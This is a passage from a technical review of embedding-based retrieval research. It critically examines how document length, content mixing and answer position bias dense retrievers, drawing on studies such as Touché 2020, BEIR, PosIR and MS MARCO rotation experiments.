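To check whether real encoders behave this way, Gao and colleagues joined ten sentences into one text and encoded it directly. The sentences were consecutive, came from separate places in one document, or were drawn at random from a whole collection. Across five embedding models and five collections, the rank correlation between $C_{\text{pair}}$ and $C_{\text{mean}}$ was between 0.82 and 0.99. This is good evidence that mixed content moves a text's embedding away from those of its sentences, but a rank correlation measures only agreement in order, so it does not confirm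 the amounts that the formula predicts.

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues tried to separate length from content. They lengthened every sentence in a collection with copies of itself, the sentences that followed it, or random sentences, and measured the average distance between the resulting texts. When the texts reached ten sentences, this distance had shrunk under all three treatments. On ArXiv abstracts with the model bge-large, it shrank about three times as much with random sentences as with copies.

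They also tested search, using 1,000 of the original sentences as queries. The correct result was the entry built from the query sentence. With copies, the correct entry almost always stayed first. With following sentences, bge-large ranked it first for 72% of the ArXiv queries when entries had two sentences and 42% when they had ten. With random sentences, the figures were 72% and 57%.

Gao and colleagues conclude that random mixing does the most damage, but in this case adding the following sentences did more. The scoring may explain this. When entries contain ten consecutive sentences, the query sentence appears in up to ten of them, but only the entry that begins with it counts as correct. A retriever can return text containing the exact query sentence and still be marked wrong. Random entries overlap in this way too, but an entry that starts a few sentences earlier also surrounds the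 query sentence with closely related text, which may make it especially likely to outrank the correct entry. Copies don't create this overlap, so the comparison somewhat understates the damage they do.

Their measure of semantic shift also partly depends on length, because it multiplies the average distance between all the sentences by the sum of the distances between neighbours, which grows with every sentence. If every pair of sentences is 0.4 apart, five sentences have a shift of 0.64 and ten have 1.44. The comparison between consecutive and random sentences is still fair because both use entries of the same length. It supports the narrower claim that, at a given length, text that changes the subject has a less distinctive embedding.

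### Attention and embedding collapse

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier explanation in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*. They found that the embeddings of longer texts cluster together, and connected this clustering with worse results on long texts. They attribute the clustering to attention, which updates each token's vector in a transformer with a weighted average over all the tokens. Averaging keeps what the tokens have in common and shrinks their differences, so they describe attention as a low-pass filter, which they argue gets stronger as the text gets longer.

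Gao and colleagues object that length cannot be the fundamental cause, because adding copies of the tokens lengthens a text without causing much clustering. This argument against the attention account is weaker than it looks, because if a text contains ten copies of every token, the attention to each distinct token adds up to almost the same share as before, and each token still averages over nearly the same mixture. The result shows that the number of tokens matters little when the content stays the same, but not whether varied content gets mixed in the attention layers or at the pooling step. With CLS pooling, the two are hard to separate because the CLS vector gathers its information through attention.

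Gao and colleagues also prove that pooling draws all the vectors in a collection closer together. For dot products the guaranteed effect is tiny, since their formula divides it by the number of vectors in the collection. With the 100 vectors of their own simulation, the average distance would fall by about 0.01 at most. A large effect requires cosine similarity and something that all the sentences share. If two documents have $m$ sentences each and every pair of sentences has cosine $r$, within and between the documents, then the cosine between the documents is

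$$\frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r} .$$

With $r = 0$, the cosine between two documents is 0 at any length. With $r = 0.5$, about the average for ArXiv sentences under bge-large, two ten-sentence documents have a cosine of 0.91, because averaging cancels what is particular to each sentence and leaves what the sentences share.

Clustering doesn't always harm search, because a ranking depends only on which documents are closer to the query than others. The average distance between ArXiv sentences is 0.23 under e5-large and 0.87 under all-mpnet-base, yet Gao and colleagues describe the performance of such models as broadly comparable. Clustering does harm search when a relevant long document is no longer distinct from irrelevant ones.

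### Short arguments in Touché 2020

Touché 2020 provides evidence from a natural collection of 49 queries on debated topics and 382,545 arguments from debating websites, each with a title and a body. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2024) investigated why BM25 kept beating neural models on this collection. For the query "Should social security be privatized?", the dense retriever Dragon+ ranked first an argument titled "Social Security R.I.B Should be Privatized", whose body was "Pass".

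BM25's top ten results averaged more than 600 words, close to the average for relevant arguments, while those of every neural model averaged under 350. Ranking the six models tested by nDCG@10 gave the same order as ranking them by the length of their results. Six models is a small sample, but one-word results like "Pass" make it plausible that length partly caused the differences in score.

The table shows the share of top-ten results that had at most 20 words and had not been judged relevant, followed by nDCG@10 at three stages. CITADEL+ keeps several vectors per document, SPLADEv2 represents a text as weights on vocabulary words, and the last three models are dense retrievers.

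| Model | Short results not judged relevant | Original data | After cleaning | With added judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.8% | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| CITADEL+ | 4.5% | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| SPLADEv2 | 14.6% | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.679 |
| Dragon+ | 26.5% | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| Contriever | 35.9% | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 |
| TAS-B | 51.6% | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

The cleaning removed every argument whose body had fewer than 20 words, about a fifth of the collection. Of the 429 removed arguments that had relevance judgments, 382 were non-relevant and only 16 were highly relevant. The cleaning also removed all the titles, which often repeated the query's words. Removing the titles alone had helped every model, especially BM25, so the gains in the table reflect both less literal matching and fewer short texts.

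Cleaning raised every dense model's score, but most of the models got no closer to BM25. TAS-B's gap to BM25 narrowed from 0.205 to 0.161, Contriever's stayed at about 0.16, and Dragon+'s grew slightly, from 0.118 to 0.127. Very short arguments therefore explain many of the bad results but not most of BM25's lead.

Missing judgments explain more of the gap to BM25. On the cleaned data, more than half of each model's top-ten results had no judgment and counted as non-relevant. Annotators with debating experience judged 1,064 more query-argument pairs and found 827 relevant. Dragon+'s gap to BM25 then fell to 0.067, the smallest of any neural model. Annotator agreement was modest (Fleiss kappa 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between the models mean little.

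Some of the remaining gap may come from truncation. The neural models could process at most 512 tokens, and many arguments are longer than that, while BM25 counts every word. Truncation differs from dilution because a relevant passage beyond the cut-off cannot affect a dense score at all.

In another test, Thakur and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise the 2,214 judged arguments and left the rest of the collection unchanged. Scores rose for Dragon+ and CITADEL+ and fell for BM25. Summaries may well be easier to represent in one vector. However, the unjudged arguments, which count as non-relevant, kept their original length, so a model that favours short texts would improve even if the summaries were no better.

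Thakur and colleagues also joined copies of a document together and checked that its score did not fall. BM25 passed for 99.6% of the pairs, Contriever for 41.8%, Dragon+ for 39.2% and TAS-B for 35.2%. Even a very small drop counts as a failure, so these results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that copies leave the nearest result in place. Thakur and colleagues attribute the failures to the models turning every document into a vector of the same size. That can't be the whole reason, because exact copies don't change a plain average of fixed sentence vectors.

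### Cosine, dot product and longer results

Dense retrievers do not all favor short documents. In *BEIR*, Thakur and colleagues found that TAS-B and another dense retriever, ANCE, returned documents of very different lengths. On Touché 2020, the median length was 14 words for TAS-B and 89 for ANCE. On TREC-COVID, it was 10 words for TAS-B and 160 for ANCE. About 42,000 of the 171,000 scientific papers in TREC-COVID have a title but no abstract.

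TAS-B and ANCE differ in their starting network, loss function and negatives, so comparing them cannot identify the cause. Thakur and colleagues therefore trained two DistilBERT models on MS MARCO with identical settings, except that one used cosine similarity and the other the dot product. The cosine model returned shorter documents on every dataset. On TREC-COVID, it favoured papers without abstracts and its nDCG@10 was 15.3 points lower than the dot-product model's, but it did better on most of the other datasets.

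They attribute the difference to vector magnitude, which was larger for longer documents and affects only the dot product. This explains why the dot-product model scored long documents higher, but not why the cosine model preferred short ones, since ignoring magnitude does not in itself favour short documents. Dilution could explain that preference, because it changes the vector's direction.

The length of the documents a retriever returns also varies with model size and the collection, even when the pooling and similarity score are the same. In *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers*, Ni, Qu and colleagues (2021) trained mean-pooled retrievers with between 110 million and 4.8 billion parameters, all using cosine similarity. On Touché 2020, the largest model returned documents about twice as long as the smallest did and had a higher nDCG@10 (0.256 compared with 0.205). On TREC-COVID,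 the largest model returned shorter documents than the smallest did and had a lower nDCG@10 (0.501 compared with 0.539).

### Why ColDeR finds brevity bias with dot products

ColDeR's retrievers showed their brevity bias with dot-product scores. This appears to conflict with the *BEIR* result, but the dot product favors long documents only if training has made their vectors large enough. Plain averaging tends to make them smaller, because the average of several vectors cannot have a greater magnitude than the largest of them, and it shrinks when they point in different directions.

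Of the nine-sentence documents in the first table, the one with unrelated filler scores 0.09 by dot product without rescaling and 0.27 by cosine similarity. The one that stays on topic scores 0.53 and 0.66. Cosine similarity partly offsets the dilution because it divides by the reduced magnitude. For a dot product to match the lone sentence's 0.80, the document with unrelated filler would need a vector with three times the magnitude of the sentence's vector, and the on-topic document would need one with 1.2 times.

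Training can produce larger vectors for longer texts, as it did in the *BEIR* experiment, but the increase isn't always large enough. Contriever, Dragon+ and TAS-B all use dot products, and all three returned short arguments on Touché 2020, so the choice of similarity score cannot fully explain TAS-B's short results.

The two experiments also measure different things. In ColDeR, the added text never names the entity, which is close to the worst case for dilution. The *BEIR* experiment measures which documents reach the top ten of a whole collection, where a long document often contains more relevant material than a short one. A retriever could return mostly long documents in the *BEIR* experiment and still prefer the lone sentence in ColDeR. Measuring magnitude and cosine separately for ColDeR's pairs would show how much each contributes to the preference.

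### Copying a text a hundred times

A longer text sometimes also gets a higher cosine. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, trained MiniLM, a small transformer, on pairs of Quora questions averaging 13.9 tokens. They compared the cosine of each pair before and after repeating both texts 100 times. For "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?", the cosine rose from 0.06 to 0.42. For two questions with nearly the same meaning, it rose from 0.50 to 0.63. Similarities also generally rose across a standard set of sentence pairs, whereas they fell in MiniLM without this training.

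Attention is their explanation again. The copies include every token except the CLS token at the start, so CLS takes a smaller share of attention and the other tokens gain. If $l_x$ is the weight that attention assigns to token $x$ before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and $l_c$ is the weight of CLS, then the share of $x$ after $m$ copies is

$$\frac{l_x}{\sum_n l_n - \frac{m-1}{m}\, l_c} .$$

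The sum covers the tokens of the original text. Xiao and colleagues point out that tokens with more weight gain more, and argue that these dominant tokens then pull the others towards them. But the formula multiplies every token's share by the same factor. If CLS initially had 20% of the attention, 100 copies would raise every other token's share by about 25%, and the ratio between a dominant token's share and a minor one's would stay the same. The derivation also leaves out the effect of position. It shows that copying can change an embedding, but doesn't fully explain a jump from 0.06 to 0.42.

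The difference between the trained and untrained networks suggests that the lengths seen in training matter. Contrastive training had spread out the embeddings of short questions evenly, but not those of the elongated texts. To fix this, Xiao and colleagues trained BERT to treat a text and its elongated copy as a matching pair. The resulting model had an average nDCG@10 of 0.259 on 14 BEIR datasets, compared with 0.220 for SimCSE, a common way of training without labelled pairs. However, their model processed up to 256 tokens in training, while the other methods used 32 or 64, so some of the gain may come from seeing longer texts.

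In a search, unlike in this test, the query stays short while the document grows. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating only one text of a pair also raised the similarity. That result conflicts with the drops on Touché 2020, so a single rule about repeated text is unlikely to hold for every retriever.

### The direction that long texts share

Two long texts can have a high cosine similarity whatever they are about, and a recent study of online discussion helps explain why. Researchers use the average cosine similarity between posts to test whether people have started to write more alike since ChatGPT arrived. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, and computed the average cosine similarity at each length.

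| Model | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, never trained to compare texts | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE-base, an embedding model | 0.452 | 0.612 |

For a third model, all-mpnet-base, the average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend. Some models trained for similarity are therefore little affected by length, but the training does not guarantee this.

This can create a trend where none exists. An earlier study by Liu, which used DeBERTa, found that conservative users' comments became more alike after December 2022, compared with the previous trend. Those comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any year and either political side, 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained.

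The cause is a direction that all the embeddings share. Liu and Shu computed the cosine between each comment's embedding and the average embedding of the whole collection. Longer comments tended to lie closer to this average, with a correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of length of 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE. Unlike copying, cutting a comment changes both its length and how much it covers, so the result fits the averaging account, in which the embedding of more varied text keeps more of what is common and less of what is particular.

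The effect on a search depends on the query too. Let $\alpha$ be the document's cosine with the common direction and $\beta$ the query's. If $g$ is the cosine between what remains of the two vectors after removing that direction, the score is

$$\cos(q,d) = \alpha\beta + g\,\sqrt{(1-\alpha^2)(1-\beta^2)} .$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 for short documents and 0.8 for long ones, and $g$ is 0.8 for relevant documents and 0 for unrelated ones.

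| Query's cosine with the common direction | Relevant, short | Relevant, long | Unrelated, short | Unrelated, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

With the same encoder, greater length lowers the relevant document's score for one query and raises it for the other. For both queries, the relevant document's lead over an unrelated document of the same length shrinks by a quarter. The formula also fits the direction of Xiao and colleagues' result. If copying moves both texts towards the common direction, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both rise, and so does the cosine between two unrelated questions.

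Short documents can also fill the top ten even when long documents score higher on average. If the embeddings of long documents cluster together, their scores for any one query must be similar, while the scores of short documents can vary more. Suppose a collection has a million documents of each kind, and the scores for each kind follow a bell curve. Short documents average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and long ones average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 1,350 short documents would then score above 0.60, and probably no long ones would.

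## How retrieval changes with the position of the answer

In ordinary collections, answers that appear late tend to be in longer documents, so position and length vary together. Fayyaz and colleagues avoided this problem in ColDeR by moving one sentence within an otherwise fixed text, and every retriever they tested favoured the version with the answer first. The models they tested were small and older. Larger tests are needed to measure how much this preference harms search results and whether current models share it, but those tests are less controlled.

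| Test | Same at every position | Different between positions |
|---|---|---|
| Move the evidence sentence | Query, sentences, total length | How well the text reads |
| Insert or delete text | Original document, amount of text | Which part the edit disturbs (there is no query) |
| Group queries by the answer's position | Collection, retriever | Queries, documents, document length |
| Group them within bands of document length | Collection, retriever, approximate length | Queries, documents |

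### Filler at the start and at the end

Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, tested embeddings without queries. They inserted Lorem Ipsum filler at the beginning, middle or end of a document, then computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered versions. A lower similarity means the filler changed the document's embedding more. They tested seven models on 200 texts from each of five collections, including medical abstracts, product reviews and essays.

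The models differ in how they register word order. Some add a learned vector for each position (absolute encoding), RoPE rotates vectors by an angle that depends on position, and ALiBi adjusts attention by the distance between tokens. Filler at the start did more damage under all three schemes. These are the average cosines when the filler was 20% of the content:

| Position encoding | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
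|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| RoPE | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Deleting text had a similar effect. When Lee and colleagues deleted half of a document's sentences from the start, the median cosine similarity was 10.6% lower than when they deleted half from the end. Deleting from the middle and deleting from the end did not have significantly different effects. Inserted filler, however, lowered the similarity less the later it appeared. Filler at the start lowered it by up to 8.5% more than filler in the middle, and by up to 12.3% more than filler at the end.

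Truncation exaggerates these differences. Three of the seven models accept at most 512 tokens, so Lee and colleagues cut off the end of longer texts. The essays run from 400 to 70,000 words, so nearly all exceed that limit. Filler added after such an essay is cut off and doesn't change the embedding. The same filler added at the start pushes part of the essay past the limit, and filler as long as the essay pushes all of it past.

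The small drop for ALiBi is also hard to interpret because one of the two ALiBi models, Mosaic-BERT, is a general language model that was not trained for retrieval. Such models can give almost any two texts a cosine similarity close to 1, as DeBERTa did with Reddit comments.

A second analysis needs no filler. Lee and colleagues approximated a document's embedding $d$ by a weighted sum of the embeddings $s_i$ of its sentences,

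$$d \approx \sum_i w_i\, s_i ,$$

and chose the weights by least squares. On average, the sum accounted for 88% of the variance in the document's embedding. If a document with two sentences gets weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the first sentence counts for a third more than the second.

Writers often put the main point first, which could explain why early sentences get larger weights. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences before encoding the text. The weights still fell with position, with correlations of −0.13 for absolute encoding, −0.12 for RoPE and −0.08 for ALiBi.

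These correlations are small; one of −0.13 means that position accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the weights. The correlation was strongest in texts of 5 to 15 sentences, at about −0.20 for absolute encoding and RoPE. Most of these texts are short enough for every model to process in full. In texts of 55 to 65 sentences, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Extra weight on only the first sentence or two could help explain this, since it would barely affect a correlation across 60 positions.

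If a document's vector lies close to the vector of its opening, the document should score higher for queries about the opening than for queries about the ending. Whether that changes a ranking depends on the competing documents, which this test does not include.

### Questions grouped by where their answers begin

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, measured rankings directly. Their first benchmark, SQuAD-PosQ, uses reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD, which records where each answer starts in a short Wikipedia passage. They grouped the questions by that starting point, from the first 100 characters to after character 500. Their second benchmark, FineWeb-PosQ, uses longer web texts and distinguishes answers in the beginning, middle and end.

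Dense retrievers and ColBERT-style late-interaction models did worse when the answer came later, with an average drop of 15.6%. BM25 and cross-encoder rerankers were less affected.

BM25 serves as a control in this test because its formula ignores word order, so any change in its scores between groups must come from the questions and passages themselves. If questions with late answers were harder in general, BM25's scores should have dropped too. The control is imperfect, because a question that contains a rare name may be easy for keyword search and hard for a dense retriever. But Yu and colleagues later trained dense retrievers that scored higher on the late group than on the early one, so the late questions are not inherently too hard for dense retrievers.

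Performance also drops for ColBERT-style models, so pooling into a single vector cannot be the whole cause. Rerankers may well be more robust because the question can influence how they represent a sentence near the end. But rerankers are also trained differently from retrievers, so the comparison cannot establish that this is the reason.

SQuAD-PosQ does not separate position from length. An answer that begins at character 600 must be in a passage of more than 600 characters, so passages in the late group are likely to be longer, and dilution could account for part of the drop.

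### The Position Sensitivity Index

Zeng and colleagues summarise the scores at different positions with the Position Sensitivity Index (PSI). If a retriever's average nDCG@10 at $m$ positions is $s_1, \dots, s_m$, then

$$\text{PSI} = 1 - \frac{\min(s_1, \dots, s_m)}{\max(s_1, \dots, s_m)} .$$

Suppose the scores are 0.80 for answers at the beginning, 0.72 in the middle and 0.60 at the end. The PSI is $1 - 0.60/0.80 = 0.25$, so the worst position scores 25% below the best.

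PSI discards much of the information in the scores. The 0.72 does not affect the result, and reversing the order of the scores leaves PSI at 0.25, so the index does not distinguish primacy bias from recency bias. Halving all three scores also leaves it at 0.25. A retriever that scores 0.20, 0.19 and 0.19 has a PSI of only 0.05, although it performs poorly at every position. Yu and colleagues therefore interpret PSI alongside the mean nDCG@10.

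PSI is also sensitive to chance, because it depends on the highest and lowest scores. If a few queries happened to lower the lowest score from 0.60 to 0.52, PSI would rise from 0.25 to 0.35. Such chance variation is more likely when the queries are divided among more positions, so a PSI from three positions is not comparable with one from 20.

### Separating position from length

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, compared positions among documents of similar length. Their benchmark, PosIR, has 310 datasets, one for each combination of 10 languages and 31 domains, with 421,708 queries in total. They built it in five steps:

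1. They sampled English and Chinese documents of up to about 2,000 tokens, on subjects from mining to sport.
2. A language model wrote questions about the first, middle or final third of a document, then located the passage that answers each question.
3. Two rerankers scored the document with and without that passage. A question stayed only if both gave the complete document a higher score. A language model also had to rate the complete document as highly relevant and the cut version as less relevant.
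4. They removed any other document that a reranker scored above the intended one, since it might also answer the question.
5. Another language model translated the English datasets into eight more languages.

The 310 datasets therefore come from 62 originals, and the translations are not independent evidence.

Zeng and colleagues then grouped the queries into four bands, each 512 tokens wide, by the length of the relevant document. Within each band, they computed nDCG@10 for 20 positions of the answer. Large differences in length therefore cannot explain a difference in nDCG@10 between positions in the same band.

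With 20 positions, some of the PSI will be due to chance. PosIR has about 42,000 queries per language, or about 525 for each position in each band if they are evenly spread. Suppose a retriever without position bias scores 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across queries. Each position's average then has a standard error of about 0.017. The best and worst of 20 such averages would typically differ by about 0.065, giving a PSI of about 0.10. Averaging over languages doesn't remove this, because PSI is never negative.

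### Ten embedding models

The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for the shortest and longest documents, and the PSI for all four bands. The values are averages over the ten languages.

| Model | nDCG@10, up to 512 tokens | nDCG@10, 1,537–2,048 | PSI, up to 512 | PSI, 513–1,024 | PSI, 1,025–1,536 | PSI, 1,537–2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-multilingual-base | 61.3 | 32.0 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
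| bge-m3 | 57.2 | 29.7 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 62.9 | 43.3 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 71.6 | 51.0 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 72.7 | 53.9 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| inf-retriever-v1-1.5b | 67.8 | 51.2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| inf-retriever-v1 | 74.7 | 54.7 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 75.8 | 52.3 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
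| KaLM-Embedding-12B | 74.0 | 27.7 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 70.5 | 16.3 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Average | 68.8 | 41.2 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The average PSI more than doubles from the shortest documents to the longest. In English alone, it rises from about 0.10 to 0.32. Newer retrievers therefore also have position bias, though much of the PSI measured on short English documents could be due to chance.

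Some models have no strong position bias even in long documents. The PSI of inf-retriever-v1 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b stays near 0.2 or below in every band. In English, both have a PSI of 0.15 for the longest documents, not far above what chance alone might produce. Yet each loses at least 20 points of nDCG@10 between the shortest and longest bands, so long documents are harder for these models to find even when the answer's position makes little difference.

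Zeng and colleagues found no clear link between PSI and model size, vector dimension, type of attention or pooling. The two least sensitive models, inf-retriever-v1 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, use different pooling. The first takes the last token's vector, and the second averages the vectors of all tokens. In the Qwen3 family, the PSI for the longest documents falls from 0.49 to 0.34 as model size increases, but this apparent benefit comes entirely from the translated datasets. The English values are 0.39, 0.41 and 0.40, and the Chinese values don't improve with size either.

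KaLM-Embedding-12B shows why PSI should be read alongside the mean score. For the longest documents, its PSI is about the same as Qwen3-Embedding-8B's, but its nDCG@10 is roughly half as high.

### A model that favours the end

Most of the ten models did worse as the evidence moved towards the end of the document. NV-Embed-v2 did better with evidence near the end, which is a recency bias. An exploratory analysis of which tokens most affect its scores also suggests this bias.

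The model's average PSI of 0.81 for the longest documents overstates its position bias. In Arabic, its nDCG@10 on these documents is 0.21 out of 100, meaning that it almost never finds the right document. Its PSI there is 1.00, which requires only that it has no successes at one position and a few at another. In English, its nDCG@10 is 47.4 and its PSI is 0.57, which is still the highest English PSI of the ten models but reflects a strong position preference in a usable retriever.

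Zeng and colleagues attribute the model's poor results on long documents in other languages to its training on mostly English and short texts. KaLM-Embedding-12B was also trained mainly on short texts and lost much of its accuracy on long ones, but it did not show the same preference for the end. Short training texts alone therefore do not explain the recency bias.

The input format can also change which position a retriever favours. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Visualized Text Retrieval*, rendered PosIR's documents as images of plain text and tested eight retrievers that process images. Seven did best when the evidence was in the middle of the page. Taller images increased the PSI and could reverse the preference, and font size had a similarly large effect.

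### Ordinary benchmarks and early answers

Model developers usually compare embeddings on general benchmarks such as MMTEB, a large multilingual collection of tasks that does not record where in a document the answer appears. Zeng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the ten models' MMTEB retrieval scores and their PosIR scores was 0.73 for documents of up to 512 tokens and 0.39 for the longest band. They conclude that MMTEB may mainly reflect performance on short documents.

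KaLM-Embedding-12B accounts for this decline. It ranks first of the ten models on MMTEB but ninth on PosIR's longest documents. Recalculating the correlations from the same scores without it gives 0.75 for the shortest documents and 0.78 for the longest. So a model's MMTEB rank can be a very poor guide to its performance on long documents, but these results don't show that MMTEB rankings are generally less reliable for them. The correlations also don't isolate position bias, because they group documents by length and a model can do badly on long documents wherever the answer is.

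Yu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that ordinary benchmarks can reward position bias. They located the evidence within documents from three BEIR datasets and found it mostly near the beginning in HotpotQA and FEVER, but more spread out in SciFact. They then compared retrievers trained only on early evidence with retrievers trained on evidence from all parts of a document. On FEVER, the early-trained retrievers had an average nDCG@10 of 0.491, against 0.357 for the others. On SciFact, they scored lower, at 0.351 against 0.393. A retriever that gives little weight to the end of documents can therefore score higher than one with less position bias if the benchmark's answers are rarely there.

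### Generated questions and reranker filters

PosIR tests each answer position with different questions, all written by a language model. A document's opening often introduces its whole subject, so a question about the opening may match the rest of the text too. A question about the final third is more likely to concern a detail. A retriever with no preference for early text could therefore do better on questions about the opening.

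The data Yu and colleagues generated suggest that questions do differ in this way. They had a language model write questions about the beginning, middle and end of Wikipedia articles. Three rerankers then scored each third of the article, and the researchers kept a question only if every reranker scored the intended third highest by a clear margin. The questions they kept included 335,650 about beginnings, 62,904 about middles and 82,682 about ends. A preference for early text within a document cannot explain this imbalance, because the rerankers scored the thirds as separate texts. Questions about the middle and end were apparently much harder to match to one part of an article.

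PosIR's experiments lack the BM25 control that SQuAD-PosQ has, but comparing the models partly makes up for this. On the same questions, gte-multilingual-base has a PSI for the longest documents about three times that of the steadier models, so the questions alone cannot explain its drop. The questions could still contribute to the smaller PSI values.

PosIR's reranker filter could hide some position bias. If a reranker misses evidence near the end of a document, deleting that evidence does not lower the document's score, and the filter removes the question. The remaining questions with late evidence would be the ones whose evidence is most conspicuous. The main reason to trust the filter is the earlier finding that rerankers are relatively robust to position. That finding rests partly on SQuAD, whose questions were written by people, so the argument is not circular. The evidence in PosIR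 also remains broadly spread across positions after filtering.

Removing documents that a reranker prefers to the intended one may make the task easier than a real search. Some of the removed documents probably did answer the question, but others may only have been close competitors. Zeng and colleagues used bge-m3 to find the candidates for removal, which might have given that model an advantage, though it still had the lowest overall score of the ten models.

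One annotator checked 500 of the English questions and judged that 490 of the marked passages contained everything needed for the answer and nothing extra, so the recorded positions are probably accurate in English. The annotator did not compare the difficulty of questions answered early in a document with those answered late, which would require moving the same evidence within each document.

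## Where position bias comes from

Position bias in dense retrievers has two main explanations. Retrievers may learn it from training data in which the answers usually come early, or the architecture may produce it whatever the data, through the way a transformer distributes attention and pools its token vectors. Comparing finished models can't separate these explanations, because models with different architectures nearly always have different training data too. A causal test has to change either the architecture or the training data and hold the other fixed.

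### Early answers in MS MARCO

In *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021) located the answers within the relevant passages of two collections. In MS MARCO, far more answers began near the start of the passage than near the end, while in SQuAD 2.0 their positions were close to uniform.

MS MARCO annotators judged a list of ten passages for each question, which may have favoured passages with early answers. SQuAD annotators started from one passage and wrote questions about it. In an earlier study by the same group, annotators who saw one question and one passage at a time selected answers evenly from all parts of the text. MS MARCO's skew may therefore come as much from how people skim a list as from how they write.

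To test whether models learn this skew, Hofstätter and colleagues cut each passage at a random word and swapped the two parts. This rotation spreads the answers evenly across positions and keeps all the words. They trained the same models on either the original or the rotated passages, then used them to reorder BM25's results.

| Model | Training passages | nDCG@10, original test | nDCG@10, rotated test |
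|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | Original | 0.373 | 0.329 |
| Dense retriever | Rotated | 0.362 | 0.364 |
| Cross-encoder | Original | 0.432 | 0.395 |
| Cross-encoder | Rotated | 0.416 | 0.415 |

Training on rotated passages removed the drop. Most of the drop on MS MARCO must come from moving the answers rather than from cutting passages mid-sentence, because the same rotation lowered the cross-encoder's score on SQuAD by less than 1%. Training on rotated passages also slightly lowered scores on the original test, where the answers come early and a preference for early text helps.

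The cross-encoder also learned the skew, even though it processes the question and passage together. Joint processing evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to position, although Zeng and colleagues found newer rerankers fairly robust.

### The stage at which the bias appears

Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, followed a single retriever through its training. It started from T5-base, a general language model, which they adapted to accept 2,048 tokens. There were three stages:

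1. In language-model pretraining, the network filled in missing words in MS MARCO documents.
2. In contrastive pretraining, it learned to match two random excerpts from the same document, without any queries.
3. In fine-tuning, it learned to match MS MARCO queries with their relevant documents.

After the first stage, the network filled gaps about equally well in every part of a document, and the document's embedding was about equally close to each tenth of the text. After the second stage, the embedding was closest to the first tenth and generally less close to later ones. This happened whether the embedding was the average of the token vectors or the vector from the network's decoder.

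Coelho and colleagues tested the fine-tuned retriever on 1,130 queries by moving each query's relevant passage to ten different positions in its document. Retrieval was better than with the unchanged documents when the passage came first, and worse when it was anywhere else. More fine-tuning on MS MARCO widened the gap. Half of the relevant passages in MS MARCO's training documents start within the first 746 characters, so few of the retriever's training examples had the relevant passage late in the document.

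These tests show when the bias appeared but not what caused it. The excerpts in the second stage came from random places, so the pairs did not favour any part of a document. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the retriever adapted to web writing, where the opening paragraphs often sum up the rest. Each excerpt was at most half as long as the input, so the second stage never covered positions beyond about token 1,024, while the test used whole documents. This gap in training could also explain some of the weakness in later parts.

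### Thirty-two controlled training runs

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of the data explanation. They used questions about the beginning, middle or end of Wikipedia articles, keeping only the questions that passed their filter of three rerankers. As a check, another language model assessed each third separately and judged that 90.4% of the kept questions were answered only in the intended third.

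From these questions they built four training sets. One contained only questions about the beginnings of documents, one only questions about middles, and one only questions about ends, while the fourth mixed the three equally. Each set had about 40,900 examples, with the same number from each of five ranges of document length. Each example's negatives came from the same length range as the example. Differences between the resulting retrievers therefore can't come from the amount of data or the length of the documents.

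They trained eight networks on each of the four sets, for a total of 32 runs. None of the networks had earlier retrieval training. Four are encoders, in which each token can attend to the whole text, and four are decoders, in which each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

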